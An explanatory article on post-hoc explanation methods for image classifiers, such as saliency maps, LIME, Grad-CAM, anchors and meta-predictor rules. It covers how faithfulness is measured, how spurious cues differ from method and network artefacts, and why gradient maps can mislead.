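# Pitfalls of automated explanation: telling a classifier's real reasons from artefacts

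## Post-hoc explanations and how they can mislead

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output, produced by a separate procedure after training. It usually concerns a black box, a trained model that people study only through the outputs it gives to inputs. For image classifiers, the explanation is often a saliency map, a picture that scores each pixel's importance to the output, normally coloured as a heat map. A saliency map is one kind of attribution, which is any assignment of importance scores to parts of an input. Researchers routinely show these maps alongside classifiers that look for breast cancer, and, as Jaheen (2026) notes in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, readers take a map that highlights the tumour as evidence that the classification is based on the cancer. They are sometimes right, but a map can misrepresent the model even when it looks convincing, or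 be accurate even when it looks absurd.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the best-known case of an explanation map that looks absurd but correctly shows what the classifier used. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it answered "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" everywhere else, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. The researchers then showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight answers were right; the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky with it. Ten of the students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned the snow or the background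 as something it might be using.

Next the students saw the same ten photographs with explanations from LIME, a method the same paper introduced. LIME hides patches of a picture at random, records how the classifier's output changes, and picks out the patches that contributed most to the answer. Afterwards, only 3 students still trusted the classifier, and 25 named the snow.

The sample is small, as Ribeiro and colleagues admit. The students also looked at the same pictures twice, so the second look alone may have helped some of them, and nobody saw a meaningless heat map for comparison. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a larger version with 240 participants and added such a control, a map of visually striking regions drawn without consulting the classifier. Participants practised on examples, then predicted the classifier's answers to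 new photographs. Those who practised with maps from a method called Grad-CAM were about 1.34 times as accurate as those who practised without maps. The ratio was 1.06 for a plain gradient map and 0.95 for the control map. Explanations can therefore reveal that a classifier relies on snow, but how well they do so depends heavily on the method used to draw the map.

### From pixels to a class score

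An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class it knows. The network in Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, had 1,000 classes and had learned them from 1.2 million labelled photographs. The raw class scores are logits. A last step, softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to one, by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results:

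$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit of class *c*. If the logits are 2 for "wolf" and 0 for "husky", the probability of "wolf" is 0.88. If the husky logit drops to −1, that probability rises to 0.95, although the wolf logit hasn't changed. A class's probability can rise merely because another class's logit falls, which is why Simonyan and colleagues worked with logits.

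An image classifier turns pixels into logits through many layers of simple arithmetic. A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across the picture, taking a weighted sum of the values under it at each position. One filter can therefore respond to the same edge or texture wherever it occurs. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

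The gradient of a logit with respect to the pixels is a list of slopes, one for each pixel value. Each slope is the rate at which the logit would change if that value rose by a tiny amount. Backpropagation computes these slopes by working backwards from the output one layer at a time, combining the slopes of successive layers with the chain rule. Engineers use it in training to adjust the network's weights. To make a saliency map, they hold the weights fixed and carry the calculation back to the pixels.

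Gradients also make it easy to fool a network. An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that a person often can't notice the change, but enough to make the model give a wrong answer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) first reported the effect, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a fast way to produce such inputs. The most famous picture from the 2014 paper, which Buckner (2020) reproduces in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, is an altered image of a panda that a network labelled a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

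Convolutional networks can have adversarial examples without bad training data, or any training at all. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that networks with random weights have them. For a picture *x* made of *d* numbers, the alteration typically needs a length of order ‖x‖/√d, which is essentially the smallest possible. A single step along the gradient finds it with high probability. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers, so the alteration is around a quarter of one per cent of the picture's magnitude, up to a constant factor. The proof assumes smooth activation functions related to the ReLU, but they conjecture that similar ideas would extend it to the ReLU itself.

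### The main families of explanation

Most post-hoc explanations of image classifiers belong to one of five families:

- Gradient methods give each pixel the size of the class score's gradient at that pixel.
- Modified backpropagation, as in guided backpropagation, runs the backward calculation with a different rule at the ReLU units, and usually yields a sharper picture.
- Grad-CAM takes the responses of a late convolutional layer, weights them by their gradients, and adds them up into a coarse map.
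- Perturbation methods blur, cover or otherwise alter parts of the picture and record what happens to the output.
- Local surrogate methods, LIME among them, fit a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input and offer the simple model as the explanation.

These methods can explain the same prediction quite differently. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that an attribution has as many unknowns as the input has features, but only one output to divide among them, so infinitely many divisions fit. Each method therefore has to choose a division by making its own assumption, for example about what it means for a pixel to be absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between methods to assumptions of this sort that users rarely see. They cite a comparison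 of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the features identically.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model behaves, and plausible if it looks right to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers often confused the two. The snow patches were a faithful explanation but an implausible reason for calling an animal a wolf. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is the dangerous kind. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a sensible-looking explanation, and wrongly believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning.

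Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because they would need to know how the model works, and anyone who knew that would not need the explanation. They are almost as wary of judging explanations by whether they improve people's decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the punctuation unconvincing, reject those answers, and do better at their task, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached any answer.

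In the husky experiment, the researchers knew that LIME had described the classifier correctly because they had planted the fault themselves and checked its effect on 60 photographs. The students' change of mind did not prove this. Someone explaining an ordinary classifier has no such prior knowledge of its faults.

A saliency map can look right on a medical image and still be a poor guide to the classifier's behaviour. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, applied several saliency methods to a classifier of breast MRI scans. In the malignant case they illustrate, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion. The researchers then removed regions from the classifier's calculation, starting with those each map marked as most important, and tracked the classifier's confidence. If a map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, leaving a small area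 under the curve. Across the test set, the area was 0.336 for the two best class-specific methods and about 0.45 for the worst, compared with 0.512 when regions were removed in random order. The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to a stronger one, but the mismatch between a map's appearance and its effect on confidence is harder to dismiss. Poolpol and colleagues suggest that a map can overlap a lesion because of the image's structure, the preprocessing or the model's built-in tendencies, without reflecting the evidence the model used.

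Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation simpler than the model only approximates it, so it will be wrong on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for different models and inputs, instead of looking for single counter-examples.

### What a surprising heat map may show

A farm might use a classifier to sort photographs of tomatoes into sound and spoiled. An engineer who asks why it labelled one photograph "spoiled" might get a heat map that looks wrong.

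The map may highlight the steel bench under the tomato. If the farm photographed its spoiled tomatoes on the bench and its sound ones in crates, the classifier may well have learned to detect steel. The map is then a true explanation of a bad model, and the bench is a spurious cue, a feature that the model really uses but that people think it should not. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, found a real example in a picture of chocolate sauce. Altering the spoon lowered the "chocolate sauce" score more than altering the jar of sauce did, probably because the training pictures for that class contain more spoons than jars. The remedy for a spurious cue is to change the data or the model, which for the farm means photographing some spoiled tomatoes in crates and training again.

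Suppose instead that the explanation comes from a program that searches for the smallest alteration that removes the "spoiled" verdict. The program returns a faint lattice of coloured dots over an empty corner of the picture, and adding the dots does make the score drop sharply. This is a network artefact, a response to unusual inputs that the network almost never receives in normal use. No camera on the farm will produce these dots, so they do not show how the classifier handles its daily photographs. Adversarial examples lie so close to ordinary pictures that a search of this kind can easily find them. More photographs of tomatoes in crates would not help. The engineer has to confine the search to alterations that resemble something a camera could record or, if somebody might attack the sorter, make the network itself more robust.

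A saliency map for a classifier that detects rotten fruit may leave an obvious black patch of rot blank. Some methods multiply each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. If the software stores black as zero, every black pixel gets a score of zero, however much the classifier depends on it. The blank patch is then a method artefact, meaning a pattern that comes from the procedure, the architecture or the image rather than from what the model learned. The engineer does not need to repair the network, but should switch to another method or choose another baseline, which is the input or filling that stands for missing information.

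Confusing these cases can do harm. An engineer who mistakes the steel bench for a quirk of the method may try other methods until a map shows the tomato, leaving the farm with a bad classifier and a map that makes it look sound. Mistaking the blank patch for a fault in the network is less dangerous but more tedious, since retraining won't remove the patch.

Real cases are less clear-cut than the tomato example. Buckner compares artefacts in neural networks to lens flares, which aren't objects in the scene but do carry information about where the light is coming from. A photographer may or may not want them, so whether something counts as an artefact depends partly on the purpose. Buckner also discusses 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who trained networks only on adversarial images and found that the networks still classified natural images well. Some of the patterns behind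 adversarial examples are therefore useful for ordinary classification too, and a response that looks like an artefact may involve features the network normally uses.

Telling the cases apart by experiment is hard as well. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, reported that no empirical test they could think of separated the effects of unnatural test images from a misbehaving model or a misbehaving attribution method. They gave up on such tests and designed their method from axioms instead. Jaheen took the other road and used a separate control for each suspect. In that study the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on or very near the cancer in 58% of mammograms of non-dense breasts, but in only 44% of those of dense breasts, where white tissue can hide a tumour. Much of the difference arose because dense breasts more often held calcifications,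 which all the methods located less well than solid lumps. The controls dealt with the other suspects:

| Suspect | Control | Result in dense breasts |
|---|---|---|
| The image | A map of conspicuous spots, made without a classifier | Also worse, but by less than the saliency maps |
| The saliency method | Grad-CAM maps from networks with random weights | No gap |
| The classifier | Filling in the lesion with surrounding tissue | The score fell less |

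After correction for the number of tests, only the method that blurs one window of the picture at a time still had a clearly larger gap than the conspicuous-spot map. Even so, the last two results suggest that some of the poor maps were probably faithful to classifiers that relied less on the cancer when the breast was dense.

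## An explanation as a rule that predicts the classifier

A heat map alone makes no testable prediction. If a map shows red over a steel bench, one engineer may conclude that the classifier's output would change without the bench, and another only that some number inside the network was large there. Fong (2020), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, sees this as a weakness of methods that pass a signal back through many layers, since it is often unclear what their highlighted regions mean and nobody can test them.

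Fong and Vedaldi proposed a stricter definition in 2017, in which an explanation is a rule that predicts how a black box will respond to certain inputs. They call such a rule a meta-predictor because it predicts the output of a classifier, which itself predicts what is in a picture. Anyone who can run the classifier can then count how often the rule is wrong.

### Robins and rotations

Formally, the black box is a function *f* from a set of possible inputs $\mathcal{X}$ to a set of outputs $\mathcal{Y}$. In Fong and Vedaldi's example the inputs are colour photographs, and *f* answers +1 if it detects a robin and −1 if it doesn't. Their simplest rule about this classifier is

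$$Q_1(x;f) = \{x \in \mathcal{X}_c \Leftrightarrow f(x) = +1\}$$

Here $\mathcal{X}_c$ is the set of all robin pictures, so the rule is that *f* answers +1 for robins and for nothing else. It is false for a robin that *f* misses, and for a sparrow that *f* takes for a robin. Fong and Vedaldi measure the rule's faithfulness by its expected prediction error:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \delta_{Q_1(x;f)}\right]$$

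The symbol δ equals 1 when the rule is true of a picture and 0 when it is false, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures from some distribution *p(x)*. A lower value means a more faithful explanation. The error of $Q_1$ is the error of the classifier, so if *f* misjudges 3% of pictures, $Q_1$ is wrong for 3% of them.

That is also why $Q_1$ is so uninformative. It is easy to understand because people recognise robins on sight, even though nobody could write out the set $\mathcal{X}_c$. But an engineer who trained *f* to recognise robins and has measured its accuracy learns nothing from the rule, although someone who found *f* in an unlabelled file would learn a great deal.

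How much people learn from an explanation therefore depends on what they already know. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, use this idea to define when an explanation is informative. They start with all the functions that a user considers possible and that agree with *f* on the input being explained, then discard those that the explanation would not fit. The explanation is informative if the remaining functions can produce fewer combinations of answers on a random sample of other inputs than the original set could. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but uninformative, because it rules out none of these functions.

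Fong and Vedaldi's next rule compares the classifier's answers to two pictures:

$$Q_2(x,x';f):\quad \text{if } x \sim_{\rm rot} x', \text{ then } f(x) = f(x')$$

The condition $x \sim_{\rm rot} x'$ means that one picture is a rotated copy of the other, so $Q_2$ is the rule that rotation never changes the classifier's answer. Nobody could tell from a classifier's accuracy whether it follows this rule, because a useless classifier that answers −1 to everything satisfies it perfectly and an excellent one may violate it.

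Measuring the error of $Q_2$ takes some care. Logicians count an if-then statement as true whenever its "if" part is false, and two photographs picked independently are practically never rotations of each other. If the average ran over all pairs, every classifier would appear perfectly rotation-invariant. Fong and Vedaldi therefore average only over pairs that do satisfy the condition:

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \delta_{Q_2(x,x';f)} \mid x \sim_{\rm rot} x'\right]$$

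In practice, an engineer would take a photograph, rotate a copy, and check whether *f* gives both the same answer.

### Choosing how much to claim

People don't have to think of every rule themselves. Fong and Vedaldi point out that a program can search a large pool of candidate rules $\mathcal{Q}$, using *n* sample inputs, for the one that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(Q) + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(Q)$$

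This is regularised risk minimisation, the method also used to train classifiers. The term $\ell_i(Q)$ is the rule's error on the *i*-th input, so the sum divided by *n* is its average error on the sample. The regulariser $\mathcal{R}$ is a penalty weighted by λ. It should discourage rules that fit the sample by luck and favour simple rules, which Fong and Vedaldi say are "hopefully" more interpretable.

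Accuracy and simplicity are still not enough, because some accurate and simple rules are empty. Fong and Vedaldi show this with a version of the rotation rule that has an adjustable maximum angle θ:

$$Q_3(x,x';f,\theta):\quad \text{if } x \sim_\theta x', \text{ then } f(x) = f(x')$$

Now the two pictures may differ by a rotation of at most θ. At θ = 0, the rule is that *f* gives identical pictures the same answer, which is always true and therefore uninformative. A rule for a larger angle implies the rules for all smaller angles, so it is more informative. Fong and Vedaldi therefore set the penalty to −θ, which rewards rules that cover larger angles.

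If rotating a picture by any angle up to some limit above zero never changes a classifier's answer, then no rotation changes it. For example, if a one-degree turn never changes the answer, a 90-degree turn can't either, because it is the same as ninety one-degree turns. A classifier of handwritten digits with this property could not tell a 6 from a 9. Searching for the largest such angle therefore makes sense only if the rule allows exceptions.

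Fong and Vedaldi offer two ways round this in a footnote. The first is for the rule to describe a classifier whose answers vary slowly with rotation. Small errors may then accumulate. If each one-degree turn changes the answer for 0.5% of pictures, ninety turns could change it for as many as 45%. The second is to define the angle as the tilt from upright. A rule about upright robins and robins tilted by up to 30 degrees then does not extend to 60 degrees, because it only covers rotations that start from an upright picture.

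An invented example shows how the search would work with an approximate rule. An engineer tests $Q_3$ at 10, 30 and 90 degrees and finds that it is wrong for 2%, 7% and 39% of pairs. The search picks the angle with the lowest value of the error minus λ times the angle:

| Maximum angle | Error | Value at λ = 0.002 | Value at λ = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.02 | **0.00** | −0.01 |
| 30° | 0.07 | 0.01 | **−0.02** |
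| 90° | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

With λ at 0.002, the explanation is "the classifier tolerates rotations of up to 10 degrees", and with λ at 0.003 it is "up to 30 degrees". λ sets how much extra error the engineer accepts for each extra degree, which is 0.2 percentage points when λ is 0.002. Moving from 10 to 30 degrees adds 5 points of error, or 0.25 points per degree, so the choice switches at λ = 0.0025.

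The classifier is the same in both cases. Its error rates are facts about it, whereas λ reflects what the engineer wants from an explanation, and a user who sees only the winning rule can't separate their effects. The simplest remedy is to publish the error at every angle. Fong did something similar with deletion masks, which specify how strongly to remove each part of an image. The 2017 method balanced a penalty on the mask's size against the mask's effect on the classifier. A later method fixes the size in advance, at values such as 5%, 10% or 20% of the picture, and shows the resulting masks side by side.

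### Other ways to define a good rule

The idea of explanations as predictors came from Ryan Turner's Model Explanation System of 2015, which Fong and Vedaldi extended from rules about classes to rules about invariance. Turner had in mind an analyst who receives an alert about possible credit card fraud and wants to know the reason for it. Turner (2016), in *A Model Explanation System*, restates the method. An explanation *E* is a yes-or-no condition that is true of the case at hand, such as "two purchases in person in the USA, followed by $1,700 in country X". Its score is

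$$S(E) = P(E(x') = 1 \mid f(x') = 1) - P(E(x') = 1 \mid f(x') = 0)$$

The score is the share of flagged cases that meet the condition, minus the share of unflagged cases that do. A condition that is true of everything scores 0, which guards against empty rules. The classifier's own decision rule would score 1. Estimating the score requires only sample inputs and the classifier's outputs for them. For a face classifier, 129,099 samples were enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a score within 0.025 of the best available.

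Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, ask for something different, namely a condition that all but guarantees the prediction. Their example is a classifier that judges the sentence "This movie is not bad" to be positive. The anchor is the presence of both "not" and "bad". To test it, the program replaces the other words at random and checks whether the answer stays positive. The precision of an anchor *A* is the share of such altered inputs *z* that get the same answer as the original *x*:

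$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z|A)}\left[\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\right]$$

$D(z|A)$ is the distribution of altered inputs that still meet the condition. The anchor's coverage is the probability that an altered input meets the condition. The best anchor is the one with the largest coverage among those whose precision very probably reaches a threshold τ, usually 0.95. There are too many candidates to try them all, so the basic search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time.

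Turner's score and an anchor's precision can differ greatly. Suppose a classifier flags one transaction in 1,000, and a condition holds for 80% of the flagged transactions and 5% of the others. Turner's score is high, at 0.75, but precision over all transactions is low, because the classifier flags only about 1.6% of those that meet the condition. The condition helps an analyst see how flagged transactions differ from the others, but it is a poor predictor of which transactions the classifier will flag.

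Coverage in Anchors corresponds to the angle in $Q_3$, and the threshold τ replaces λ. If the engineer in the rotation example allowed at most 5% errors, the answer would be 10 degrees, and with at most 10% it would be 30 degrees. The result still depends on a number somebody has to choose, but "at most 5% errors" is much easier to discuss with a user than "λ = 0.002".

LIME, the method from the husky experiment, looks more like Fong and Vedaldi's search. Ribeiro and colleagues define its explanation of an input *x* as the simple model *g* that minimises

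$$\Omega(g) + \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl[f(z) - g(z')\bigr]^2$$

Here *z* is a copy of the picture with some patches greyed out, and *g* predicts the classifier's score from *z'*, a list of the patches that remain. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original, so errors on them count for more. The penalty Ω rules out explanations with more than a set number of patches.

Unlike −θ or coverage, this formula doesn't reward a rule for applying widely. The weights fix the neighbourhood in advance, and users don't see where it ends. In the paper on anchors, a LIME explanation of one sentence gives "not" a positive weight, which could lead a reader to expect "not" to have a positive weight in a sentence containing "not good" too.

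Fong and Vedaldi also allow for local rules, which predict *f* only near one input. An example is the first-order Taylor expansion behind gradient maps. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods can be understood as local rules, including LIME, plain gradients and occlusion, which covers parts of the input in turn. Each fits a linear model to the classifier, and they differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM do not fit this scheme.

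A sufficient reason is a set of input features that keeps the prediction the same as long as those features keep their values. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, distinguish three versions according to what happens to the remaining features. If the features are the pixels of a black patch on a tomato, and the verdict is "spoiled", the versions are:

- **Baseline:** the verdict survives when one fixed filling, such as plain grey, replaces the rest of the picture.
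- **Probabilistic:** the verdict survives with at least a set probability when the rest of the picture comes from some distribution, such as other photographs from the farm. An anchor that fixes certain patches is a reason of this kind.
- **Robust:** the verdict survives every possible change to the rest of the picture, up to a set size.

The whole picture is trivially a sufficient reason, just as $Q_3$ is trivially true at zero degrees, so researchers look for the smallest one. Bassan and colleagues prove that this is NP-complete for networks with ReLU units even in the baseline version, so no known algorithm is fast on every case. The other two versions are thought to be harder, and even roughly approximating the smallest size is NP-hard. These are worst-case results, and practical shortcuts exist, but they tend to return sets that are too large or don't preserve the prediction. Bassan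 and colleagues instead train the network to output a small sufficient set with each answer. This changes the model, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain a classifier already in use.

### The choice of inputs

All these definitions except the robust version of sufficiency depend on which inputs the test uses and how often each kind occurs. In the rotation example, suppose the engineer's 39% came from pairs spread evenly over all angles up to 90 degrees. The three error rates then imply that the answer changed for 2% of pairs up to 10 degrees apart, 9.5% of pairs between 10 and 30 degrees apart, and 55% of pairs more than 30 degrees apart.

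A camera on a steady tripod would produce a different mix of angles. If 90% of its pairs were at most 10 degrees apart, with 5% in each of the other two bands, the 90-degree rule would be wrong only about 5% of the time and would easily be selected at λ = 0.002. The explanation would change from "tolerates 10 degrees" to "tolerates 90 degrees" even though the classifier's weights stayed the same.

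Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, accept this and conclude that people may have to measure faithfulness again in every new setting. They split faithfulness into consistency and sufficiency. Consistency is how often inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. Sufficiency is how often inputs that share the property named in an explanation get the same prediction, whatever their own explanations are. If "contains a zebra" explains why a classifier labelled one landscape "savannah", other landscapes with zebras should get that label too, including one whose own explanation is "contains a baobab tree". For anchors, sufficiency is the same as precision. Both measures are averages over the inputs that occur in practice, so an explanation that ignores marsupials might score well when an animal recogniser is used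 in North America and badly when it is used in Australia.

Han and colleagues argue that looking for the best explanation is futile without naming the inputs it should cover. They prove that if an explanation works well in one neighbourhood of inputs, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least as large as the gap between the classifier and the whole class of simple models. If the classifier is itself one of these simple models, the gap is zero and the theorem sets no meaningful limit.

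This reply seems fair. A classifier's accuracy also depends on the test set, and few people conclude that accuracy is meaningless. But a faithfulness figure is worth little without a description of the inputs, and a vendor could pick inputs that make an explanation look good. Robust sufficient reasons avoid the averaging, but they must hold even for adversarial alterations that no camera would produce, so a network artefact can determine which pixels belong to the reason.

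Günther and colleagues prove that an anchor with less than perfect precision, meaning a rule with exceptions, is uninformative if *f* could be a decision tree (a flow chart of yes-or-no questions) of any depth. For any finite list of other inputs and any answers to them, some deep tree gives those answers and keeps the stated precision by treating a tiny region around each listed input as an exception. The same anchor becomes informative if the user knows that the tree has a limited depth.

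The result is less damaging than it sounds, because the definition does not take into account that an explanation can make an answer unlikely. If an anchor has 95% precision, someone who draws new inputs from the same distribution can expect the stated answer 19 times out of 20. A loan applicant who wants to know what the system will do in one particular case has no such assurance. Günther and colleagues worry mainly about uses like the loan applicant's, and think the problem is less serious when engineers use explanations to debug a model.

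### What a classifier does and how it does it

Fong and Vedaldi distinguish what a black box has learned to do (the relation between its inputs and outputs) from how it does it (its internal mechanism), and say that they mainly address the first. All the rules above refer to *f* only through its outputs, so two networks that always give the same outputs satisfy the same rules, even if one of them works by looking up memorised cases.

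Fong compares studying a classifier's inputs and outputs to a skin-prick allergy test, and studying its internals to a medical scan. Fong and Vedaldi found that an image classifier needed about 8 of the 256 units in a late layer to recognise "person" and about 64 to recognise "airplane", which no rule about inputs and outputs could have revealed. *Understanding models via visualizations and attribution* (Vedaldi, 2019) adds the question of how a network learns, and places spurious correlations under the question of what a network does. On that view, an engineer can discover that a classifier relies on a steel bench without examining its internals.

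A rule may predict a classifier well and still name the wrong features. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that even a near-perfect imitation of a black box might use completely different features from the original. Its example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS scores with a linear model and, according to the paper, was wrong to conclude that COMPAS relied on the same features as that model.

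The tomato sorter has the same problem. If every spoiled tomato in the farm's photographs lies on the steel bench, "there is steel in the picture" and "there is rot on the tomato" predict the verdict equally well. More photographs of the same kind won't separate the two rules, but a picture of a spoiled tomato in a crate will, because the rules make different predictions about it. Fong and Vedaldi's framework allows for such tests, since they hold that the meaning of an explanation depends largely on how one varies the input. Rules about altered pictures can show which features affect the classifier's answer, but they leave the mechanism unknown.

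The 2018 paper also argues that a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the model, which would make the original model unnecessary. This is true of an explanation meant to replace the whole classifier, but a rule that makes a narrower claim can be completely faithful without being identical to the model. For example, $Q_2$ could hold without exception for many different classifiers and be a true and useful statement about each of them.

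Turner's results on a German credit dataset show how much such partial rules can leave out. The data had 48 features, but 99% of the explanations mentioned either the applicant's credit history or the status of the applicant's checking account. When Turner restricted the model to those two features, its predictions differed from the original model's on 22.4% of the test cases. The explanations had identified what best distinguished the model's positive answers from its negative ones, but much of its behaviour depended on other features.

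A rule that only predicts outputs can still strongly suggest that something is wrong with how a classifier produces them. In their paper on anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues examined a system that answers questions about pictures. When asked what animal was in a photograph, it correctly answered "dog", and the anchor for that answer was the single word "What". The system also answered "dog" to "What floor is featured in this picture?" and to a nonsensical question about a toenail in a flowchart. The anchor does not reveal the mechanism, but it makes it hard to believe that the system relied much on the rest of the question.

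### Accurate rules that nobody can read

A perfect copy of the classifier is a meta-predictor with no errors. The error term does not rule it out, so only the pool of candidate rules and the penalty can keep explanations readable. Fong and Vedaldi do not define interpretability, but they call $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ interpretable because people already understand what a robin and a rotation are.

Turner defines which conditions are simple enough by listing the permitted explanations in advance. This works well for conditions such as "the applicant has no checking account", but in the face experiment the permitted conditions were weighted sums over the whole image. The explanation of why a classifier had recognised Colin Powell was that the product of the photograph and a computed template had a "net white balance" of 1.6%, above a threshold of 0.5%. This explanation scored 0.865, far higher than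 the 0.491 of the best credit rule, yet Turner had to mark the important areas in red for the reader. The marks showed shading on the chin and below one eye, probably because many of the training photographs were lit from the same side.

LIME limits the number of patches instead. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as readable depends on the audience, and that a restricted vocabulary can leave no good explanation to find. If a classifier calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no selection of patches will show that. A linear model may also fit poorly even close to the input. They suggest estimating how faithful each explanation is, showing users the estimate, and perhaps using it to choose between several types of rule. Users can then see when a rule is unfaithful, though the estimate doesn't improve the rule itself.

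Dasgupta and colleagues consider human understanding too hard to define, so they use a narrower requirement that can be checked. They call explanations intelligible if one can always determine, ideally by eye, whether a given explanation applies to a given input. "Contains a zebra" meets this requirement. A list of LIME weights often does not, because it comes without a statement of which inputs it is valid for. They also prove that sampling can verify the faithfulness of a black-box explanation system only if each of its explanations applies to many inputs. A rule that applies to a single photograph may be true, but it cannot be tested on any others.

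Neither requirement guarantees that a person who reads the rule will predict the classifier's output correctly. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) originally defined precision by whether the reader predicts correctly.

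## What the input gradient measures and where it misleads

A gradient saliency map shows the slopes of a linear formula that closely predicts a class score for pictures almost identical to the one being explained. Most problems with gradient maps arise because people want to know the effect of larger changes, such as removing the steel bench from the tomato sorter's picture.

### A linear formula for one picture

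Simonyan and colleagues start from a classifier so simple that nobody would need a map to understand it. Its score for class *c* is a weighted sum of the pixel values:

$$S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$$

Here *I* is the picture written as one list of numbers, $w_c$ holds a weight for each number, and $b_c$ is a constant. A pixel with a large weight, positive or negative, has a large effect on the score, so the sizes of the weights can serve as importance scores.

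A deep network is not a weighted sum, but a weighted sum approximates it close to any given picture $I_0$. This is the first-order Taylor expansion:

$$S_c(I) \approx S_c(I_0) + w^T(I - I_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

If the score is 4 and the slope at some pixel is 2, brightening that pixel by 0.01 should raise the score to about 4.02. Brightening it by 1 won't necessarily raise the score to 6.

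To draw the map, Simonyan and colleagues compute *w* with a single run of backpropagation, drop the signs, and give each pixel the largest of its three colour slopes. Without signs, a reader can't tell whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that unsigned maps of everyday photographs were clearer. They suggest that the sign often depends on the setting, since a dark ball on a bright background would produce slopes of the opposite sign to a bright ball on a dark one. They also cap the most extreme slopes, because a few outliers can leave the rest of the map almost black. Such choices can greatly change a reader's impression even though the classifier stays the same.

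The gradient is the true derivative of the score, so it correctly describes the effect of tiny changes to the image. The "wolf" and "husky" logits have different gradients, so one photograph yields a different map for each. The maps also contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them as the starting point for a program that drew boxes around objects, and entered it in a 2013 competition that allowed five guesses per picture. Its error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner and 50.0% for their own entry the year before. The earlier entry had learned from examples with the objects' positions marked, while the 2013 network had learned only from class labels. However, part of the program's performance came from a separate step that grouped pixels by colour, and the evidence a classifier uses is not always in the object itself.

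### The same map for every picture

Fong and Vedaldi use the simple linear classifier to object to gradient maps. Its gradient is its list of weights, which is the same for every picture. Suppose the classifier has weights (3, 1) and a constant of zero, and a two-pixel picture has values (0, 5). The gradient is (3, 1), so the map marks the first pixel as more important, although that pixel is black and contributes nothing to the score of 5. A picture with values (5, 0) would get the same map. Fong and Vedaldi conclude that such a map cannot show what is salient in a particular image. They think a milder form of this problem explains why the gradient maps of deep networks are so diffuse, with strong responses where a person can see nothing relevant.

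They trace the problem to the kind of change that the Taylor expansion describes. It lets every pixel vary in any direction, whereas someone who asks which part of a picture matters usually wants to know what would happen if that part were missing. Fong and Vedaldi therefore multiply the picture by a mask *m*, which has the value 1 where a pixel stays and 0 where it disappears. They then differentiate with respect to the mask:

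$$\left.\frac{\partial f(x_0 \odot m)}{\partial m}\right|_{m=(1,\ldots,1)} = \nabla f(x_0) \odot x_0$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The factor $x_0$ comes from the chain rule, because the same 1% dimming changes a bright pixel's value more than a dark one's. The result is called gradient times input. In the example it is (0, 5), which accounts for the whole score.

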